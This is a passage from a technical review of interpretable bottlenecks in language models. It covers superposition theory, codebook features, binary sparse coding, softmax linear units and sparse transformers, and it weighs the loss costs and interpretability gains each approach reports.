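Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly when features should share dimensions in a small network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. The answer depends on *kurtosis*, k, a measure of how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. If k is 3 or less, features never share dimensions in the best network. If k is above 3, features share when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is the importance at which a feature gets a whole dimension. A feature that equals +a or −a with total probability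 p, and is otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p. At p = 0.05, features share over a nearly tenfold range of importance. A rule of one feature per dimension would force the network to drop many of them.

### One feature per unit

Fifty copies of the two-feature example make a network with 100 features in 50 dimensions. At p = 0.05, its expected error is 0.25 if features share dimensions and 2.5 if each dimension holds only one feature. Doubling the width to 100 dimensions would remove the error. The basic prediction for interpretable bottlenecks is therefore that limiting each unit to one feature raises the loss at a fixed width, or requires more width for the same loss.

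A limit on the number of active units can also cause a loss that extra width doesn't fix. If there are 100,000 features and each is on for one token in 1,000, a typical token has about 100 active features. A bottleneck that allows only 8 active units must then drop or merge most of those features, however wide it is.

But a neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough dimensions to represent each one separately. Scherlis and colleagues point out that features can lie at right angles to each other but at an angle to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to several features even though no two features overlap. Rotating the representation would then make each neuron readable without reducing performance.

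Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that training can also mix features when doing so doesn't lower the loss. They projected 512 features at random into 64 numbers, with about 8 features active in each example, and trained a network with one hidden layer to recover them. With 1,024 hidden neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of neurons that responded to only one feature. In one network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron to themselves.

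They then produced such networks deliberately by starting every neuron with a bias of about −1, which keeps it silent unless its input is strong. A small penalty on the biases slowly moved them towards zero until the neurons began to fire and could be trained. With 16 to 128 hidden neurons, the loss was indistinguishable from that of networks with an ordinary starting bias. It was slightly higher with 256, 384 or 512 hidden neurons, and lower when there were more neurons than the 512 features.

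So at some widths, readable neurons don't raise the loss. But narrow networks had higher losses than wide ones whichever bias they started with, and widening the layer kept lowering the loss noticeably until there were more neurons than features. Wider layers also take more compute. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by removing connections at random, but even modest sparsity raised the loss significantly.

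Their result is still partly encouraging for bottlenecks, because the 64 input numbers held all 512 features in superposition and the wider hidden layer could separate them. A network might therefore keep a compact residual stream and read from it with wide, interpretable layers. The separation depended on few features being active at once. Single-meaning neurons became less common once about 16 features were active at a time, and almost none were left at about 128.

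Elhage and colleagues argue that compute is a more basic limit than the number of neurons. A model that used compute only on active neurons could replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones and use about the same compute, because the dedicated neurons would rarely be active together. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of the compute on inactive neurons by dividing their neurons into groups and running only a few groups for each token. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, suggested that single-meaning neurons might be impractical until orders of magnitude more compute was available. Mack and colleagues later estimated a smaller compute multiplier, 8 to 14, for their sparse bottleneck, though their features are not guaranteed to have single meanings.

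Giving up superposition may also make a network less vulnerable to small, harmful input changes. When features overlap, someone can disturb an important feature by slightly changing many others. Elhage and colleagues tested their toy networks with small input changes chosen to do as much damage as possible, and vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Similar failures in real networks have other plausible causes, and the researchers were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains them.

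### Why so many directions fit

An m-dimensional space can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two random unit vectors is a sum of m small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions.

A standard probability bound shows that a space of m dimensions can hold at least about $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions with every pairwise inner product below ε in size. For m = 1,024, that is 28,000 directions at ε = 0.2 and 10 billion at ε = 0.3. Careful design can fit more directions than random choice for a given overlap, and Mack and colleagues use a dictionary in 1,024 dimensions whose inner products never exceed about 0.06.

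However, most of these directions have to be inactive at any moment. If k random directions in m dimensions are active at full strength, their interference with any other direction is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. In 1,024 dimensions, this is 0.09 for 8 active features and 0.5 for 256, which is half the strength of a fully active feature.

Results from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from fewer measurements, turn this into a limit on the number of features. Recovering a vector with k nonzero entries out of n takes a number of dimensions proportional to at least k log(n/k). If each feature is on with probability p, then k is about pn, and the limit becomes

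$$n \lesssim \frac{m}{p\,\log(1/p)}$$

up to a constant factor. The number of recoverable features therefore grows only in proportion to the width at a fixed p, although it grows quickly as features get rarer. Going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.001 raises the limit 6.7 times. A readable layer with one unit per feature would need to widen by the same factor to hold everything that the shared representation could.

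### Computing with overlapping features

Storing and recovering features is easier than computing with them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the computation in the toy models from both Elhage's and Scherlis's groups as largely trivial. A better test is whether a network can compute new features from existing ones while the features overlap.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers networks that compute the logical AND of every pair of on-off features, which is on only when both features are on. The readable solution uses one neuron per pair, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so 100 features need 4,950 neurons. Pairs can instead share neurons, with each neuron reading a random subset of the features and firing if at least two of them are on. A later layer then estimates the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons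 whose subsets contain both features. Other active features wrongly trigger some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are on.

Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the interference. A network of width $d$ can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They see weak evidence of similar error correction in GPT-2 small, where slight changes to a hidden state often have very little effect on the output. If large models also correct errors this way, a bottleneck that disturbs the hidden state only slightly may add little loss.

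*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to show that the number of features a layer can compute also has an upper limit. A network that can be set to compute any list of M pairwise ANDs needs different parameters for each list, and specifying one of the many possible lists takes at least on the order of M log M bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The paper's construction comes close to this limit when only a few inputs are active.

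Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take about 20 neurons to represent, about 4,500 to compute in superposition, and a million to compute with one neuron each. The one-neuron-each layer is about 220 times wider than the superposed one. But a neuron that computes a single AND needs only two input weights and a bias, so a million of them have about 3 million parameters, while a dense layer of 4,500 neurons has about 20 million weights. In this idealised case, the readable layer needs more neurons but fewer parameters. Training it efficiently would require hardware that handles sparse connections well and a way to learn which connections to keep.

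Hänni and colleagues prove that a simple linear detector can recover the AND of any pair of input features from a wide enough layer with random weights, even though the network has learned nothing and no later layer uses the result. Finding a feature in a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck has to preserve it.

### From toy models to language models

Some observations of real networks fit the toy models. Elhage and colleagues note that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of neurons with several meanings rises in later layers, where features are more specific and probably rarer. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has extra neurons, which is also consistent with readable networks needing more neurons. Both observations could have other explanations.

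Predicting the performance loss for a particular language model would require knowing how many features it has, which nobody does. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who found about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger. How often features occur is also uncertain. Language models contain information about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens, but Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features is sparse.

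Real features are also correlated, which can increase or remove the benefit of sharing. In the two-feature example, the error from sharing is 2q, where q is the probability that both features are on. For independent features at p = 0.05, q is 0.0025. If each feature is on half the time that the other is, q is 0.025, and sharing is no better than dropping one. If the two never occur together, q is zero and sharing causes no error. Trained toy networks followed this pattern, placing features that occurred together at right angles when there was room, and features that excluded each other in opposite directions. A readable bottleneck would lose most from separating features that rarely or never occur together, because an ordinary network can pack those together almost without error.

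The toy networks have to recover every feature, while a language model needs only those that affect its predictions. A squared error of 0.05 also has no fixed equivalent in nats. The toy models are a reason to expect a loss gap at fixed width, and to expect it to shrink as the bottleneck widens, but they can't be used to predict its size in a language model.

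## Fine-tuning a trained language model with discrete codes

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues inserted their codebooks into trained language models, fine-tuned the models and codebooks together, and measured how much the loss rose. In their larger model, it rose by between 0.14 and 0.62 nats, depending on where they put the codebooks and how many codes could be active at once. The work was published at ICML in 2024.

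### From VQ-VAE to codebooks

Engineers have long used vector quantisation to compress signals. Sender and receiver hold the same list of vectors, and the sender transmits only the number of the nearest entry. In 2017 Aaron van den Oord and colleagues built the idea into a neural network, the *vector-quantised variational autoencoder* or VQ-VAE. An encoder turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector $z_e$. The network replaces this vector with the nearest code, $z_q$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024) gives the training loss as

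$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e] - z_q\|^2 + \beta\,\|z_e - \mathrm{sg}[z_q]\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input and sg ("stop-gradient") tells the training algorithm to treat whatever is in the brackets as a constant. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output, and the third moves the encoder's output towards the code, with a strength set by β.

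The encoder can't learn from the first term directly, because a small change in $z_e$ rarely changes which code is nearest. The straight-through estimator therefore computes the gradient at the code $z_q$ and copies it to $z_e$. If moving the code in some direction would lower the loss, the encoder's output moves in that direction, and after enough steps a different code may become the nearest. The copied gradient is approximate, since $z_e$ and $z_q$ are different points, but it is often good enough to train with.

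A VQ-VAE passes all its information through a single bottleneck. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a version for text that uses T5, an older language model. T5's encoder produces a vector for each token, and the decoder receives only the codes nearest to those vectors. Tamkin and colleagues instead put codes in every layer of a transformer that predicts the next token.

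### Inside a codebook layer

Suppose a layer produces the activation (3, 4) and its codebook contains the codes (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). Their cosine similarities to the activation are 0.99, 0.80 and 0.60. With k = 2, the layer outputs the sum of the two most similar codes, (1, 1) + (0, 2) = (1, 3). The activation (6, 8) points in the same direction, so it gives the same output. The network can include a code in the sum or leave it out, but can't scale it.

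Because cosine similarity ignores length, the code (10, 10) would be chosen exactly as often as (1, 1). Nothing in the selection rule stops the codes from growing, and they often did, which made training unstable. Tamkin and colleagues therefore added a reconstruction term to the language-modelling loss, with equal weight. This term is the mean squared error between the codebook's input and output, and it serves the same purpose as the second term in the VQ-VAE loss. A stop-gradient on the input makes the term update only the codes. Without the stop-gradient, the term damaged the model's abilities. They left out any counterpart to the third VQ-VAE term, which would pull the activations towards the codes.

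### What gets past the codes

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, feedforward blocks process each token separately, and both add their outputs to a transformer's residual stream. In the codebook models, each attention head has its own codebook, while each feedforward block has one for its whole output.

The losses that Tamkin and colleagues report for language models come from networks with codes on either the attention heads or the feedforward blocks, but not both. If the codes are on the attention heads, everything that moves from one token to another has to pass through a code, but the feedforward blocks still write continuous vectors. If the codes are on the feedforward blocks, the attention heads can carry any amount of detail from earlier tokens without using a code.

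The residual stream stays continuous in both designs. Tamkin and colleagues left it intact because deep networks are hard to optimise otherwise. As a result, a list of active codes is an incomplete record of what the model uses.

### A test with known states

The transformer that learned the artificial machine, with its 100 two-digit states, has four layers and 128-dimensional vectors. Those 128 dimensions are far too few to give each of the 686 combinations of a state and a following digit its own neuron. In the results below, "valid moves" is the share of moves in generated sequences that the machine allows.

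| Codes on | Active codes (k) | Codebook size | Loss | Token accuracy | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and feedforward | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and feedforward | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
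| Attention and feedforward | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Adding codes to the attention heads alone barely reduces performance. With one code on every component, more than a third of the moves are invalid, yet the loss rises by only 0.09 nats and token accuracy drops by about one percentage point.

The loss is insensitive because most of it comes from randomness that no model could predict. Each choice among ten equally likely states adds at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, or 1.15 per digit. The original model is about 0.03 nats per digit above that minimum, and the one-code model is about 0.12 above it, four times as far. Ordinary text also has a large unpredictable part, so a small increase in loss there could hide a serious decline in a particular skill.

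Even so, the one-code model generates fewer valid moves than its loss implies. Its loss is about 0.24 nats per state above the floor, so it must give valid moves an average probability of at least $e^{-0.24}$, or 79%, but only 64% of its generated moves were valid. This is probably because loss is measured on correct sequences, while during generation the model has to continue from its own mistakes. An invalid digit creates a context that never occurred in training, and the codes may handle it badly.

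Allowing more active codes recovers nearly all the lost performance, though the codebook size also changes between rows, so the increase in k may not explain all of the improvement. But 128 active codes is not a very restrictive bottleneck for a vector of 128 numbers. By the bit count used earlier, 128 codes from 20,000 can carry about 1,110 bits, more than half of what the vector holds at 16 bits per number.

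Tamkin and colleagues took their evidence of interpretability from the one-code model. That model has codes that detect states with 97.1% precision, but it gets a third of its moves wrong. They don't report the precision of codes in the 128-code model, which performs about as well as the original.

Even the one-code model is only partly readable. One code in a middle feedforward layer is easy to interpret because it fires only on the 0 of state 40, but the researchers could find no pattern in when some other codes fire. A single layer can also hold different kinds of information on the first and second digits of a state, so a statement such as "this layer stores the current state" may be true at only half the positions.

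### The loss gap in language models

The larger language model was the 24-layer Pythia 410M. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned it with and without codes on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the next smaller Pythia model without codes.

| Model | Loss | Loss gap | Rise in perplexity | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codes | 2.41 | – | – | 50.52% |
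| Attention codes, k = 64 | 2.55 | 0.14 | 15% | 48.44% |
| Grouped feedforward codes, k = 64 | 2.57 | 0.16 | 17% | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codes | 2.72 | 0.31 | 36% | 46.75% |
| Attention codes, k = 8 | 2.74 | 0.33 | 39% | 46.68% |
| Feedforward codes, k = 100 | 3.03 | 0.62 | 86% | 42.47% |

Using eight codes per attention head reduces performance about as much as replacing the model with one that has 60% fewer parameters, and the smaller model would also need less compute and memory. The codebooks cut the 410M model's speed from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second, or to 7.2 with FAISS, a library for fast nearest-neighbour search. They also add about 246 million parameters to the original 410 million, because each of the 384 attention heads has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers.

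Tamkin and colleagues summarise their results more favourably, saying that the bottleneck can shrink the information in an activation vector more than 100-fold while accuracy usually falls by less than 5%. With k = 8, the loss is below 5 only in percentage points, since accuracy falls by 3.8 points, or 7.6% of its original value. The 100-fold figure is consistent with comparing one codebook's 91 bits with a whole hidden state of 1,024 numbers. But each attention codebook replaces the output of a single head, which has only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16 bits each, so the reduction there is about 11-fold.

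With k = 64 the bottleneck is looser still. Each head's output is a sum of 64 vectors in a 64-dimensional space, and the codes can carry 554 of the original 1,024 bits. There is also much more to interpret, since 24,576 codes are active for every token across all layers, compared with 3,072 when k = 8. The k = 64 model has the smallest gap in the table, 0.14 nats, but its hidden computation is hardly sparse, even though it is discrete.

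Feedforward codes did worst, and raising k brought diminishing returns. Grouped codebooks helped much more. They split the feedforward output into 16 chunks of 64 numbers, each with its own codebook, which multiplies the possible combinations. With 64 codes per chunk, chosen from a list of 10,000, a layer can pass on about 8,900 bits, compared with 804 for the ungrouped version.

However, part of that improvement came from the higher learning rate mentioned earlier, which only the grouped model used. Similar tuning might narrow the gaps for the other codebook models too, so the table is best read as the results of one team's first attempt.

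The ranking was different in the small model of children's stories, which has one layer and 21 million parameters. Eight codes per attention head caused the gap of 0.09 nats reported earlier, while 100 feedforward codes gave the same loss as fine-tuning without codes and slightly better token accuracy (59.47% against 59.27%). In the 24-layer model, feedforward codes hurt performance the most. The difference may arise because errors build up when each of the 24 layers rounds off its output and later layers compute with the result. It may also arise because the stories are much simpler than Wikipedia. Separating the two explanations would require a one-layer model of Wikipedia or a deep model of the stories.

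None of these figures is for a language model with codes on both kinds of component. In the artificial machine, putting codes on both reduced performance far more than putting them on attention alone.

### Why the weights have to change

Much of the performance depends on training the network along with the codes. When Tamkin and colleagues trained both, using attention codes on the 24-layer model, token accuracy was 46.2%. When they froze the network and trained only the codes to predict the next token, accuracy fell to 31.2%. Training the codes only to reconstruct the activations gave 28.4%.

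Those frozen runs probably exaggerate the difference. In the one-layer story model, codes trained only to reconstruct reached 51.7%, while codes trained to predict the next token, which is what the test measures, reached 47.1%. With good tuning, the codes trained on prediction should do at least as well, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't tune each variant exhaustively. Still, a 15-point gap seems too large for tuning alone to explain.

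A model trained from random weights reached 38.5% accuracy on Wikipedia, but as with the artificial machine, part of the drop could come from less total training.

Codebooks require fine-tuning the network, which limits their uses. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this produces a new network, whose codes describe its own computation rather than the original model's. This is fine for someone who wants to build a readable model, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to check a model already in use, since the fine-tuned copy may have learned to do the same task in another way.

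### What the codes offer in return

Tamkin and colleagues compared codes with neurons on real text. They picked codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a text-matching rule for each. They then searched the whole network for the neuron that best detected the same pattern at equal recall. The codes had over 30% higher precision on average. The researchers point out that the comparison somewhat favours the codes, because they wrote the rules to fit codes that already looked interpretable. Searching the whole network for the best neuron partly made up for this.

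The test also leaves out every code that had no recognizable pattern. The researchers could make sense of most codes in the one-layer models, but according to a Stanford AI Lab summary, many in the 24-layer model "appear uninterpretable at a glance". Nobody counted them, so the share of that model's codes that a person can interpret is unknown.

Steering gives stronger evidence because it tests what the codes do. The researchers looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens in a passage and kept those that seemed to track its topic. They then forced these codes on while the k = 8 attention model wrote new text. They either replaced only the least similar of a head's eight codes with a topic code or, in a stronger version, replaced all eight with copies of that code.

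| Topic | Texts mentioning it, unsteered | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The video-game result with all codes replaced required changes to only 4 of the model's 384 heads. In many of the sample texts, the topic appears several words in, where it fits, even though the code is on from the start. In the version published in 2024, Tamkin and colleagues also steered the gender of pronouns.

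The evidence for the gentler intervention is weaker for films and songs. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition, and with samples that small the rises of 15 and 12.5 points could be due to chance. The stronger intervention works for every topic, but it removes everything else those heads would have contributed. The scoring only checks for words such as "film" or "league", so a text that mentions the topic counts as a success even if it makes no sense.

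*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) reports much less encouraging results outside language models. It studied agents that learn a model of their surroundings, in a simulated environment called Crafter. The codes were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to be unique and did little to separate concepts. Eaton and colleagues suggest that vector quantisation may be fundamentally insufficient for interpretability. Their networks differ from transformers in many ways, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a code will have a clear meaning merely because it is discrete.

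### Are on-off codes easier to read?

Sparse autoencoders also describe a hidden state with a few active units, but they let each unit vary in strength. Tamkin and colleagues argue that this makes the units harder to interpret. A strength of 0.52 might mean that a feature is weakly present, or it might reflect uncertainty about whether the feature is present. A single direction can also represent two features, one with positive values and one with negative values. Mack and colleagues later found that positive and negative activations of the same unit in their sparse bottleneck usually had unrelated meanings, so they counted each unit as two.

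Many properties come in degrees. A review can be mildly or extremely negative, and a single on-off code can't express the difference. Tamkin and colleagues argue that a network could use several codes for different degrees, or spread them over neighbouring tokens. That is possible, but it uses up codes, and a reader would have to recognise which ones belong together.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) directly tested the effect of removing strengths. They trained *transcoders* for language models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. A transcoder predicts a feedforward block's output from its input through a small number of active units. In one version the units had continuous strengths, and in the other they were either 0 or 1.

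Quirke and colleagues wanted to fix a problem seen in one continuous unit, which fired strongly inside the documentation of Python code but weakly in all sorts of unrelated text. On-off units had a higher average explanation score, but inserting them into the language model raised the loss more than inserting continuous units did.

In the smaller model, though, the gain in interpretability disappeared once Quirke and colleagues weighted each unit by how often it fired. Some on-off units had come to fire very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No continuous unit fired on more than 10% of tokens. The researchers suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the frequent on-off units. They conclude that they can't recommend on-off units for most purposes.

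A single run on the larger model was more favourable to the on-off units, which scored 0.801 with frequency weighting, compared with 0.658 for the continuous ones. One run is weak evidence, though, and the scores can make a unit look better than it is. A unit for words about searching had a perfect score even though it missed several uses of "search" in passages where it fired.

Codebooks could have the same problem. In the one-layer story model, a few codes fired extremely often and most hardly fired. Tamkin and colleagues chose codes to score that looked interpretable, and didn't weight their precision scores by frequency. If the busiest codes are the least readable, we can't infer much from those scores about most of what passes through the bottleneck. But codebook models have one advantage over Quirke's transcoders, since the rest of the network can adapt to the codes during fine-tuning.

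### Has the cost come down?

Later researchers have mostly used discrete codes for other purposes. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses them as an extra training target. The model averages its hidden states over groups of four tokens, learns codebooks for the averages, and predicts the next group's average as a weighted mixture of codes. It then adds this prediction to the ordinary hidden states.

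This lowered perplexity on web text. With a GPT-2 design of 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues got 14.40, compared with 14.94 for an ordinary model given extra layers to match its size, a gain of about 0.04 nats. But the continuous hidden states still reach every later layer, so the codes add information without removing any. The result therefore shows that learning to predict codes can help a language model, but not how well a model performs when it has to compute with them.

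Other work leaves the language model unchanged and uses codes to describe it. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains a codebook on the hidden states of a frozen model, so that tokens with similar meanings share a code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) found that such codes can separate uses of the same word. For example, "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. These codes don't lower the model's performance if its predictions don't depend on them, but the model can then use information that the codes miss.

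None of these results shows that passing a language model's computation through discrete codes loses less performance than it did in 2023. Size is one obstacle to trying it on larger models. Mack and colleagues estimated that giving every layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model a conventional top-k layer, with a long learned list of directions much like a codebook, increased the total to 4.5 billion parameters and slowed training by a factor of 3.15. With a longer list, the total would have been 14.2 billion, too many to fit in memory under their training set-up. Their own design computes each direction when it is needed instead of storing the list, but its active units have continuous strengths, so it is not discrete.

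## Training language models with sparse activations from scratch

Several teams have trained language models whose activations are sparse from the first step, whereas codebook models start out dense and then have to adapt to their bottleneck. The compute these sparse models need ranges from less than a dense model needs to an estimated 8 to 14 times as much. The difference depends mainly on which vectors are sparse and how much compute the network needs to choose its active units.

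### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a gentle form of sparsity in which every neuron can still fire, but strong neurons suppress weak ones. They replaced the usual *activation function* of the feedforward blocks, the formula that turns the neurons' inputs into outputs, with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each number by its fraction turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour features that have their own neurons.

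With this change alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. In the same study, a 5% change in model size usually changed the loss by about 0.01 nats. At that rate, the penalty would be roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats.

The penalty disappeared when the researchers added a *LayerNorm*, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, right after the activation function. The new models, which ranged from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

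The neurons also seemed easier to interpret. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. They found one for about 60% of neurons in sparse models with 1 to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was much smaller in the largest model, with 64 layers, where the figures were 42% and 33%.

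However, LayerNorm can undo the suppression. SoLU shrinks the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same output it would give for the original vector. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look negligible before LayerNorm but still reach the rest of the network at full strength.

Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models used this route. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One researcher sorted about a thousand examples of its activity, taken before and after LayerNorm, by whether they were related to those words. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to them after LayerNorm than before. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but the team had the same impression of other neurons.

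The recovery in performance is circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came when the network could again use small, spread-out activations. It isn't conclusive, because LayerNorm can also make a network easier to train, which was the original reason for adding it. In a later note, the researchers also became more pessimistic about their ratings. A neuron's strongest firings can all fit one description while its weaker firings mean something else, especially in a design that favors strong firings that are easy to describe.

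### How much width makes up for sparsity

A top-k rule closes this route by setting weak activations to exactly zero. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues applies such a rule to its feedforward neurons, and they trained 35 versions of it to measure the effect on loss. All have five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and all saw about 4.9 billion tokens of simple children's stories. The versions differ in M, the number of feedforward neurons per residual-stream dimension, which runs from 1 to 64, and in K, the number of neurons that can be active at once. K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The final validation loss roughly follows

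$$L = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}.$$

Halving K multiplies the loss by $2^{0.015} \approx 1.010$, a rise of about 1%, or 0.015 nats at a loss of 1.47. To cancel that rise, M has to grow by a factor of

$$2^{0.015/0.038} \approx 1.31,$$

so the layer needs about 31% more neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 takes three halvings and about 2.3 times the width. The confidence intervals on the two exponents leave some room, and at their extremes the extra width per halving could be anywhere from 25% to 44%.

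Those amounts are modest, but the step from dense to sparse is bigger. The version described earlier, with M = 32 and K = 8, needs eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss (M = 4). The formula is less useful for this step because Korznikov and colleagues don't state what value of K they used for the seven models without a limit.

They suggest that extra width may be practical, because mixture-of-experts models already widen their feedforward layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute. But those models skip most of their neurons, whereas a plain top-k layer must calculate the input to all 8,192 before selecting the eight largest. Even with software that skips the inactive neurons afterwards, the sparse layer needs about four times as many multiplications as the dense layer it matches (2.1 million per token against 0.52 million). To benefit from sparsity,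 the network needs a way to find the active neurons with less computation.

The formula also shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond these 35 models. For M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.441, but the trained model reached 1.466. That error of 0.025 nats is larger than the effect of halving K. All the models use the same random seed, so it is unknown how much of the scatter is due to chance. They also have the same depth and residual-stream size, and the text is very simple. If a token in a scientific article has far more active features than a token in a children's story, a limit of eight neurons could raise the loss on scientific text more than the formula suggests.

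Dead neurons are another limit, because a neuron that never ranks among the top K gets no gradient. Every 1,000 training steps, Korznikov and colleagues assigned new random weights to any neuron that almost never fired. Even so, 22.9% of neurons were dead at M = 64 and K = 8, compared with 3.5% at M = 32. Increasing M further at such a small K may therefore add fewer useful neurons than the formula predicts.

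One experiment shows more directly what the extra neurons are for. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one sparse layer of 8,192. The imitation was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, but the dense neurons had mixed meanings. A typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time. Superposition predicts this mixing, and the evidence here comes from text rather than made-up features. The researchers don't report how much the language model's loss would rise with the dense layer in place, so the result can't be converted into nats.

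The sparse neurons also form small circuits. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep the expected word at 95% or more of its original probability when the researchers silenced all the others. The median was 12 neurons. But a circuit that can produce a prediction may not fully explain it. Three neurons could reproduce the prediction "mirror", yet silencing them left the word with about 90% of its original probability, so other neurons can also produce it.

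### Computing features instead of storing them

The ParityTransformer of Mack and colleagues instead makes the vector that enters each feedforward block sparse. At a width of 2,048, a conventional learned list of 32,768 directions would take 67 million numbers per layer. It would also use graphics processors inefficiently, because they have to fetch each direction from memory before using it and do very little work per fetch when a rare feature fires only once in a batch.

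Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate uses a fixed set of the number's bits, and its value is positive if an even number of those bits are ones and negative if an odd number are. The name "parity" refers to this test. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. In a space of four dimensions, a coordinate that uses the first and third bits has the value +1/2, because both are ones, and a coordinate that uses the first and second bits has the value −1/2, because only one of them is. In 2,048 dimensions, each coordinate's value is plus or minus $1/\sqrt{2048}$, and a table of 2,048 rows and 22 columns of bits is enough to generate about 4.2 million directions. They took the table from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that no two directions overlap by more than about 0.04.

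The 1.3-billion-parameter model then processes each token as follows:

1. The encoder looks at the 2,048 coordinates of the hidden state and keeps 16 of them. These coordinates are themselves the first 2,048 features, so the encoder can read their scores directly.
2. Each of the 16 has a fixed set of "child" features, whose numbers come from flipping certain bits in the parent's number. The encoder scores only these children and keeps the best 32.
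3. The decoder multiplies each of the 48 chosen directions by its score, adds them up and rescales the sum to the length of the original hidden state.
4. The feedforward block receives this sum and nothing else.

The savings from step 2 are easiest to see in a smaller model with a third level. There, 32 active parents have up to 256 children each, so the encoder scores at most 8,192 of the 131,072 features on the last level. But the encoder can miss a feature that fits the hidden state well if none of that feature's parents is active.

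In early experiments, up to 90% of the features died during training. Mack and colleagues fixed this by comparing each feature's score with its own running average and spread, so that a feature is selected when its score is unusually strong for that feature. This eliminated dead features without forcing all features to fire equally often.

The 48 active features, with 16-bit strengths, can carry at most about 1,260 bits (calculated by the method used earlier for codebooks), compared with 32,768 for the full hidden state. The sparse transformer doesn't restrict its feedforward input at all. The bottleneck guarantees that a feedforward block can't use anything about the current token's state that is missing from the list of active features, but attention heads still read the full residual stream, and feedforward blocks can write any vector back to it. Mack and colleagues also tried the bottleneck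 in front of the attention heads and got a similar loss, but the features were harder to interpret.

### Where the multiplier of 8 to 14 comes from

Mack and colleagues trained every ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, then looked for a dense model with nearly the same loss. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Training tokens | Loss | LAMBADA accuracy |
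|---|---|---|---|
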